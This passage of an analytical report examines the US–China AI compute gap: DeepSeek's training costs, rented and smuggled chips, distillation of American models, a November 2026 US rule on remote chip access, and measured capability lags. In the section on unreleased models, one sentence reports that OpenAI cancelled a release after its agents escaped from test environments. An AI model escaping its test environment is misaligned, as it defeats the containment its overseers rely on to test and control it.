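At the speed of V3's chips, that is about 128 million H800 GPU-hours, or $260 million at $2 an hour. If the final run made up 10 to 23 per cent of research compute, as Denain and Wu found at other labs, the whole effort would cost between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion. At ordinary rental prices, the $7.4 billion DeepSeek was raising would have covered that, though Liang may have been counting expensive post-training and the cost of serving such a large model, or the higher prices Chinese buyers face. But the 20,000 chips would not have been enough, because the final run alone would have occupied all of them for about nine months.

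Even so, American companies have much more to spend. An August 2026 article on the Chinese portal NetEase puts Alibaba's capital spending for the 2026 fiscal year at about 126 billion yuan (roughly $18 billion), mostly on hardware. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon together planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, an average of at least $50 billion each. DeepSeek's first funding round was slightly larger than the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, but DeepSeek's money also has to cover staff and later years.

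By 2026, Tencent and Alibaba were probably limited by chips rather than money. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's chips would let them expand quickly until they reached the limit of their much smaller budgets. Start-ups are already closer to that limit. Zhipu and MiniMax raised $1 billion between them in January. That would buy about 24,000 chips if they spent it on nothing else, at the $42,000 per chip that SemiAnalysis's estimates imply for DeepSeek's fleet.

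## Rented chips abroad, distillation and the November 2026 rule

Chinese labs complained of too few chips, but they never had to rely only on those they could legally import. They also rented restricted chips in other countries, used smuggled ones and trained their models on the answers of American models. Models such as V4 therefore don't show what a lab could do if the controls fully worked. In November 2026 the US government moved to stop the renting, while American labs were making their models harder to copy.

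### Renting chips in other countries

A lab can train a model on chips thousands of kilometres away. Its engineers send text and software to a data centre, control the training run over the internet and download the trained parameters. At one byte each, V4-Pro's parameters would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

US rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over a network fell outside the export rules. The bureau repeated this advice in 2014. From November 2023, anyone selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China needed a licence, even if the chips were going to Malaysia. But a Malaysian company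 could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to the Chinese company.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that exporters could not tell whether the older restriction on sales still applied, because the rule had absorbed part of it. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it did. The bureau added that data-centre operators acting in good faith did not have to stop what they were already doing.

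The size of this trade is hard to establish because rental contracts are private, but some large companies took part. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. An index quoted on the same page put the rental price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. If a B300 trains about as fast as a B200, V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost about $25 million at that price, which a well-funded Chinese lab could easily have afforded.

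### Smuggled chips

The largest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, the firm that counted DeepSeek's chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and 1 million chips. The several thousand Blackwells that DeepSeek allegedly obtained would be less than 1 per cent of that. Even a million H100s, which are older and slower than Blackwells, would have more than twice the 8-bit processing capacity of all the Ascend 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026.

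The public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan, where most of these servers come from, records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country that made them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. By value, China reports 75 times as much server trade between the two as Taiwan does.

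Mismatches of this kind are normal, and the customs category also covers ordinary servers that China can buy freely. Nanos and colleagues use price to distinguish these from restricted servers. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary ones. The researchers estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

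At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or about 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. That isn't enough to account for 1.5 gigawatts. Earlier years would add to the total, and so would chips re-exported from the United States, which the firm believes are the largest source. But most of the estimate seems to depend on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it.

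Nvidia used to dismiss reports of chip smuggling, but its chief executive has reportedly admitted that some chips were diverted. Smuggling was probably large enough to matter to Chinese AI as a whole, though the 1.5 gigawatt figure is one firm's estimate.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The technique is standard, and DeepSeek used it to combine V4's specialists into one model. The dispute is about labs that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

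Distillation saves compute because a weaker model needs many attempts to produce a good training example. If a model solves a hard problem once in 16 attempts, its developer has to generate and check about 16 answers to get one correct solution. A stronger model that nearly always succeeds supplies the solution in one attempt, running on an American company's chips. The Chinese lab still has to pre-train its own model and find chips to serve users. But its reported GPU-hours leave out the compute that went into the American model, so the lab looks more efficient than it is.

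OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and in February 2026 it repeated the accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

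Even if all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges had become training examples, they would amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used for R1. MiniMax's 13 million could have made a much larger difference. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, so the true totals may be higher, but it also competes with these labs and has argued for tighter chip controls.

DeepSeek has answered part of the charge. During R1's peer review, it said the model had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 could have learned from them indirectly. This reply came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address Claude.

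### What the November rule requires

The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China, during which Huang temporarily lost his job. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The Information had already reported, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, that the rule had been in preparation for some time.

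The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres, wherever they are, that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent company is. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier that knows its advanced chips are going to such a data centre needs a licence. If a data centre starts serving these companies only after it has received its chips, the owner or operator needs the licence. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products or videos for users.

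"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm. This is the processing score from the 2022 rule, added up over all the chips involved. An H100 scores about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200 scores about 36,000, so the limit is about 333 B200s. At the speed V3's chips achieved, 760 H100s would complete some of the training runs behind Chinese models in the following times.

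| Training run | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| R1, starting from V3 | 8 days |
| V4-Flash, pre-training | about 110 days |
| V3, pre-training | about 145 days |
| V4-Pro, pre-training | about 430 days |
| A model with 800 billion activated parameters, the size Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford | about 19 years |

Without a licence, a lab could therefore still rent enough chips to repeat R1's reinforcement learning or, given enough time, V3's pre-training. It could not train a model much larger than V4-Pro in a useful time. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one, so a lab might rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected places. These would be useless for one large training run but good for experiments and for serving users. The bureau has not settled how it will add up chips rented this way, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting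 on this point.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company from there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The bureau also threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against governments that tolerate evasion.

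The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. This matters for Chinese companies that hope to replace Nvidia's chips with their own designs.

The provisions don't all apply at the same time.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 and 16 November 2026 | The bureau announces the rule and files the text; nothing applies yet |
| 19 November 2026 | The Federal Register publishes the rule, and the licence requirements take effect |
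| 30-day grace period | Some shipments already on their way can still go ahead under the old rules |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence to continue |

The February date is 90 days after the rule took effect. According to the text, operators who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", so the clearest threat is the loss of new chips. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

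### The first reported effects

Suppliers reacted before the February deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom.

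Rental prices moved less, with the hourly price of a B300 falling 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Operators may have expected to find other customers for most of the capacity, although many Chinese contracts could also continue until February. Asian data centres were already approaching American clients. If they succeed, the rule will give American labs more computing power as well as leaving Chinese labs with less.

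The most specific report on Chinese labs is a Reuters story of 26 November, carried by The Business Times. Two unnamed people said Z.AI had planned to release its next main model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Z.AI had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but this person said the new US restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI did not immediately comment.

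Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. If the sources are right, the delay so far shows that Z.AI depended on American models, which is a different weakness from a shortage of chips. From now on both problems will affect the model, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much of any further delay each one caused.

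Moonshot's forecast is more directly about chips. If each major model needs a fixed amount of compute, the time between releases is:

months between releases = compute for one model ÷ compute available each month

Doubling the interval from six months to twelve then means losing half the compute, so the forecast implies that Moonshot gets at least half of its compute abroad. The people who described the forecast may have wanted to make the new rule look harmful or to prepare customers for a wait. But a lab that expected better methods to replace the lost chips would have no reason to forecast such a long delay.

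Z.AI's response partly supports the other side. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI will have got much of the benefit of a larger model without the chips needed to train one. But it was still trying to finish the larger model, so it evidently didn't regard the new design as a full replacement.

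### Whether the rule will speed up Chinese chipmaking

Experts quoted in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story in the Deccan Chronicle, expected the restrictions to reduce Chinese access to chips in the short term but also to give Beijing another reason to develop its own. Jensen Huang made a similar argument in 2025. It is more persuasive now because renting Nvidia chips abroad let Chinese labs avoid Huawei's difficult hardware. Labs that lose this option will have to adapt more of their software to Chinese chips, and their engineers will find faults that Huawei can fix.

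But Huawei already couldn't make enough chips to meet demand before the rule. More demand brings in money that pays for factories over several years, but money can't quickly replace the manufacturing machines and high-bandwidth memory that Washington restricts. According to a caption in the same story, the United States is considering tighter limits on both. So in 2027 the rule will probably take away more computing power than it adds through Chinese chipmaking. After that, the balance depends on how well China can make chips without foreign machines.

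### Doubts about enforcement

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as an important step. But there are still several ways around it. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The rule covers exports, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

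Suppliers have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but a Chinese lab can rent through an intermediary whose ownership is hard to trace. The exemption for recommender systems is another difficulty because the chips that choose videos for a shopping or social media app can also train a language model. To tell the two uses apart, an operator would have to monitor what its customers run, which they usually want to keep private.

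The rule's origin may also complicate enforcement. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. The bureau now has to interpret and apply a text that others drafted. Because it reviews applications case by case, a later change of policy could also let many rentals continue without a change to the rule.

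Even perfect enforcement would not remove the chips already smuggled into China. If they stay useful for about four years, as earlier generations did, Blackwells that arrived in 2026 could still matter in 2030.

### A test of whether efficiency can replace chips

Despite these gaps, the rule allows a better test of whether efficiency can replace chips than DeepSeek V3 did. V3 ran on H800s that were legal when High-Flyer bought them. Now some labs may lose a large part of their compute within a few months. If efficiency can make up for the loss, these labs should release major models about as often as before and stay about as far behind American ones.

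If better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model to a third each year, that compute halves in about seven and a half months. A lab that lost half its chips could then train the model it had planned about seven and a half months late, provided it kept finding or copying better methods with fewer chips for experiments. But American labs would have made progress in the meantime, so the Chinese lab would have to improve its methods faster than they do to avoid falling further behind.

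The result will be easier to interpret if researchers compare labs with each other.

| What happens in 2027 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rentals stop, but releases and lag hardly change | Better methods made up for the lost chips |
| Labs that rented abroad slow down, while those with enough chips in China don't | The loss of compute caused the delay |
| Labs slow down wherever their chips are | Safeguards against distillation, or another common cause |
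| Nothing changes and rentals continue through intermediaries | The rule failed, so there was no test |

The type of weakness could also help show whether a lab is short of compute or can no longer copy American models. V3.2 and V4-Flash suggest that too little pre-training compute leads to poor knowledge of obscure facts. A lab that can no longer copy American models would be more likely to fall behind in reasoning, coding and agent work, where good examples are expensive to make.

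Release dates alone could mislead, because a lab can give an improved old model a new version number. The lag in capability is harder to disguise, but it will respond slowly to the rule. Labs can keep using many of their rented chips until 17 February 2027, and a large training run takes about three months, followed by post-training. Models released in early 2027 will mostly come from compute that the labs had before the rule took effect, so useful evidence is unlikely before the middle of the year.

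## The compute gap and the capability gap at the end of 2026

American developers had far more compute than Chinese ones even before the November rule. In a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, Pilz and Khan estimated that the five largest US developers had about ten times as much, on average, as the five largest Chinese ones. Yet most recent tests put the best Chinese models only two to eight months behind. A simple formula for converting a compute gap into a lag in months predicts a longer lag than that for a tenfold gap.

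### How large the compute gap is

Chinese labs use a mixture of H800s, H20s, Huawei Ascends and smuggled or rented Blackwells, so chip counts alone would be a misleading measure of their compute. Pilz and Khan convert each developer's stock into B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300s with the same processing capacity. At 8-bit precision, one B300 equals about 2.3 H100s or 15 H20s.

By this measure, DeepSeek has about 35,000 B300-equivalents and OpenAI has 1.8 million, 51 times as many. DeepSeek's 35,000 equal roughly 80,000 H100s, but according to leaked minutes of Liang's investor meeting in May 2026, the company had only about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. DeepSeek may have bought or rented many more since then, or one of the figures may be wrong. Liang also reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had a twentieth of the compute of the leading US companies, which seems too high a fraction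 if the comparison is with OpenAI.

No developer publishes a full list of its chips, so the 80 per cent interval around the tenfold estimate runs from 6 to 18. The unit also measures chips' theoretical performance, and Ascends are hard to run near their maximum speed, so a fleet with many of them may deliver less computing power than its rating. Blablová and Rahman say in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the biggest Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, so the error probably isn't large for them.

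The ratio falls to about 8 when Pilz and Khan sort compute by the home country of its users. A cluster in Malaysia that works for Alibaba then counts as Chinese, whoever owns the building and the chips. The ratio is about 6 when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their own memory, because Chinese companies bought many H20s, which have a fifteenth of a B300's processing speed but half its memory bandwidth. China's shortage is therefore milder for inference than for training, at least in theory.

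The Institute for Progress has argued for tighter chip controls, but other estimates are not far from its own. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself, a ratio of 7. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so clusters that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count for neither country. Dan Wang also gives a ratio of about 7 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives 9.

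### How far behind Chinese models have been since R1

The most convenient series of lags comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which covers models whose parameters anyone can download, including most leading Chinese models. Raschka measures the time from the first day a proprietary model matched an open model's score to the day the open model's parameters became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. R1 was 130 days behind, which is the time between OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the release of R1.

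R1 led many people to think the lag would soon disappear. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that China would probably match US models that year, while the United States kept its lead in total compute. The prediction about compute was right, but Chinese models did not match US models in 2025, at least on the US government's tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested R1 and two later DeepSeek models in September 2025. The best of them, V3.1, trailed the best American model on almost every one of 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. Two months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking became the best Chinese model, but CAISI rated it only a modest improvement on V3.1.

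DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and at least three estimates exist of how far it trailed the leading models. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind on standard reasoning tests. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. Britain's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills and placed V4-Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were eight and five months old at the time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

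Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and some people concluded that China had caught up, as in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of front-end coding. Raschka puts its lag at 95 days. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index.

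| Model | Measured by | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis's long-run index | 4.3 |
| Leading open models, most of 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | Standard reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
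| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis's long-run index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis's long-run index | 2.1 |

The last figure, 64 days, had grown to 93 by 3 December, because K3.1 Pro's lag increases by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Raschka used the date Moonshot released the model's parameters, 12 days after putting it online on 23 October. Using the earlier date gives 52 days instead of 64.

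The capability gap has held since R1 and may have narrowed by a month or two. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, and CAISI finds that the US lead has tended to be about eight. Raschka's figures and the British cyber tests show some narrowing in 2026. DeepSeek's position looks worse than China's as a whole, because Moonshot has taken over as the leading Chinese lab on these tests.

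Earlier attempts to extrapolate a narrowing trend have done badly. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe this projection, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days.

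### Why the tests disagree

CAISI's results for V4 show how much depends on the choice of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private version (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
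| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

All three models score close to the maximum in mathematics, so the test can't separate them, and V4-Pro scores higher than Opus 4.6. The gaps are larger in the last three rows, and none of those tests appears in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek could not have used PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier.

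Private tests are a better guide than public ones because a developer can tune a model to a public test, sometimes unintentionally, when the questions and answers end up in the training text. DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work are consistent with the private results. They placed V4-Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

To combine the tests, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

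chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4-Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what a model can do.

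CAISI's political ties give some reason to question its neutrality. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, and the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI finalized its tests before it saw V4's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

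Popularity tests tend to show the smallest gaps. On Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the US–China gap at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, based on Arena ratings of 1,503 for Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model. The percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.6 per cent without changing any prediction. A 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. According to the index, R1 briefly matched the top US model in February 2025, although it was behind at the time by Raschka's method and in CAISI's later tests.

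Results also vary by field. K3 succeeded in front-end coding, but two weeks later the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest American models on cyber tasks, though it was too early for a full verdict.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one fixed set of benchmarks can't measure the gap over several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Followers look close to the leaders on an old test because all the models score near the maximum. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. If that's right, Chinese models have become more of a commercial threat since R1, even though the lag has barely changed.

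Many of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's average open–closed gap as about four months, compared with the seven for Chinese models. Part of the difference is probably because the best open models were often American in the early years. By December 2026, Chinese open models had overtaken American ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for K3.1 Pro.

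### Models that labs keep to themselves

All these measurements start from release dates, but a lab has a model before it releases it. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. The lag between the labs themselves is:

lag between labs = lag between releases + US delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If an American lab tests a model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese lab tests for one month, a measured lag of three months between releases is really a lag of six months in capability. Lennart Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have," and nobody outside the labs knows how long these delays are.

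American release delays may be getting longer. Parrack mentions that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, after its agents had escaped from test environments. A cancelled release keeps the public American score lower than it would have been, so a Chinese lab seems to catch up without having improved. This could explain some of the narrowing of the gap in late 2026, though Anthropic and Google were still releasing new models. A lab can also use an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

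### The lag that a tenfold gap should produce

Suppose a follower has a fraction 1/R of the leader's compute and uses it equally well. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The leader was at the follower's present level t years ago, where gᵗ = R. So:

lag in years ≈ ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI's trend shows compute growing 4.6-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a combined yearly growth factor, g, of about 13. If the compute gap, R, is 10-fold, the lag is ln R ÷ ln g = 2.30 ÷ 2.56 = 0.90 years, or nearly 11 months. The interval for R of 6 to 18 gives a lag of 8.4 to 13.5 months.

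The efficiency trend is less certain than the growth in compute, so the next table keeps compute growth at 4.6-fold and varies the efficiency rate. The rates are the lower end of the 2024 interval, the 2024 estimate, the 2025 estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues, and the lower MIRI figure. The last column is DeepSeek's ratio to OpenAI.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag at R = 6 | Lag at R = 10 | Lag at R = 18 | Lag at R = 51 |
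|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 8-fold | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 2.8-fold | 13-fold | 8 months | 11 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 28-fold | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 16-fold | 74-fold | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |

The lag is not very sensitive to the ratio. At 13-fold growth, doubling the leader's advantage adds only 3.2 months. The ratio of 20 that Liang gave investors gives a lag of 14 months, within the 12 to 18 months he reportedly estimated.

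At 13-fold growth, Epoch AI's estimate of seven months and CAISI's of eight are slightly below the predicted range. Both are well within the range if efficiency improves sixfold a year. Raschka's estimate of two to three months is below the range in every row. V4-Pro was at most eight months behind by the estimates above, and the lowest prediction for DeepSeek is 11 months, so DeepSeek does better than the formula in every row.

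The formula can also convert a lag into a compute gap. With 13-fold annual growth, a seven-month lag means that Chinese labs perform as if they had 1/4.5 of the American labs' effective compute, though they physically have a tenth. Something other than physical compute makes up the factor of 2.2 between those figures. The factor is about 5 for K3.1 Pro, which lags by 93 days, and about 9 for DeepSeek, which lags by eight months.

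### Why the measured lag is shorter

Better efficiency is the explanation people drew from V3, but the evidence for it is thin. In 2024 Liang thought Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. CAISI's price comparisons give a rough check on the newer models. In 2025 an American model of similar ability cost 35 per cent less to use than V3.1. V4-Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences across all seven ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. Prices include profit margins and cover only inference, but they suggest that DeepSeek has caught up in efficiency, though a ninefold advantage is hard to believe.

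Distillation explains some of the results better. In July the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weakness in cyber tasks supports the charge. American companies limit what their models will do in cyber tasks, so a lab that trained on their answers would learn less about these tasks than about ordinary coding. This evidence is only circumstantial, because Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills. Z.AI's delay with GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence that a Chinese lab depended on the outputs of American models.

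American labs have many users to serve, but this probably doesn't erase their advantage in research compute, because Chinese labs have users too. Lin Junyang said that deliveries took up most of his team's compute at Alibaba. If American labs had ten times as much compute in total and Chinese labs used only a fifth of theirs to serve users, American labs would have to use 64 per cent of theirs that way for the gap in research compute to narrow to 4.5 times. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic used about 40 per cent.

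Chinese labs get help with serving from American cloud infrastructure, because anyone can run an open model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that this infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. This doesn't use the Chinese labs' own chips, but they also earn less from it. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies have only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

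How labs divide their research compute may matter more. In Denain and Wu's figures, the share used for final training runs was 1.3 times as large at Z.ai as at OpenAI, and 2.4 times as large at MiniMax. If that still held for the larger developers, a tenfold gap in research compute would shrink to between 4.2 and 7.8 times for final runs, and the predicted lag would be 7 to 10 months. That would explain Epoch AI's average even if Chinese labs were no more efficient. But a lab that uses so little of its compute for experiments must get its methods elsewhere, most obviously from published papers, staff who leave other labs, and the leading models.

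*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects a fivefold US lead in compute to leave China only three to six months behind. The first reason it gives is that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. This helps explain why a large lead in total national compute would produce a small lag, since five American labs that repeat one another's experiments don't advance five times as fast as one. It explains less about the tenfold figure, which already compares the average developer on each side.

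The compute gap may also be too new to have had its full effect. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that leading US labs had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. For that ratio the formula predicts a lag of 3 to 5 months, and R1 was 4.3 months behind, a good match for such rough inputs. If the ratio then rose steadily from 3 to 10 by December 2026, it would have been about 7 in the middle of that year, when labs were training the models they released in the autumn. That lowers the predicted lag from 11 months to 9. The delay between training and release therefore explains a month or two of the difference for China's leading labs, and probably more for DeepSeek, whose ratio to OpenAI has grown much faster.

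No single explanation accounts for K3.1 Pro's performance. Most likely, Chinese labs copy what works, by legitimate and illegitimate means, and then put an unusually large share of their compute into the final model. Raschka's index may also somewhat overstate open models' capabilities, since they are far behind on private tests.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Part of the compute gap would exist even without export controls, because American companies have more money. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also tentatively estimates that the controls made their compute 60 per cent more expensive. Together, these estimates imply that Chinese companies bought about 16 per cent as much compute as American ones.

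| | Compute ratio | Lag at 13-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| With the controls | 6.4 | 8.7 months |
| Same spending, without the controls | 4 | 6.5 months |
| Difference | | 2.2 months |

On these numbers, the controls slow Chinese AI by about two months, and most of the lag comes from smaller budgets. The two-month estimate is probably too low, because it treats the controls as a price increase, while companies such as Tencent couldn't get all the chips they could afford. If Chinese companies had spent half as much as American ones instead of a quarter, the compute ratio without controls would have been 2, and the delay caused by the controls would have been 5.4 months. The estimate also leaves out the time engineers spent on Huawei's hardware.

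### Whether the lag should grow

More compute also speeds up research, because a lab can run more experiments at once and employ more AI systems as researchers. Parrack gives one leading US lab about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The two numbers imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute:

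√3.5 ≈ 1.9
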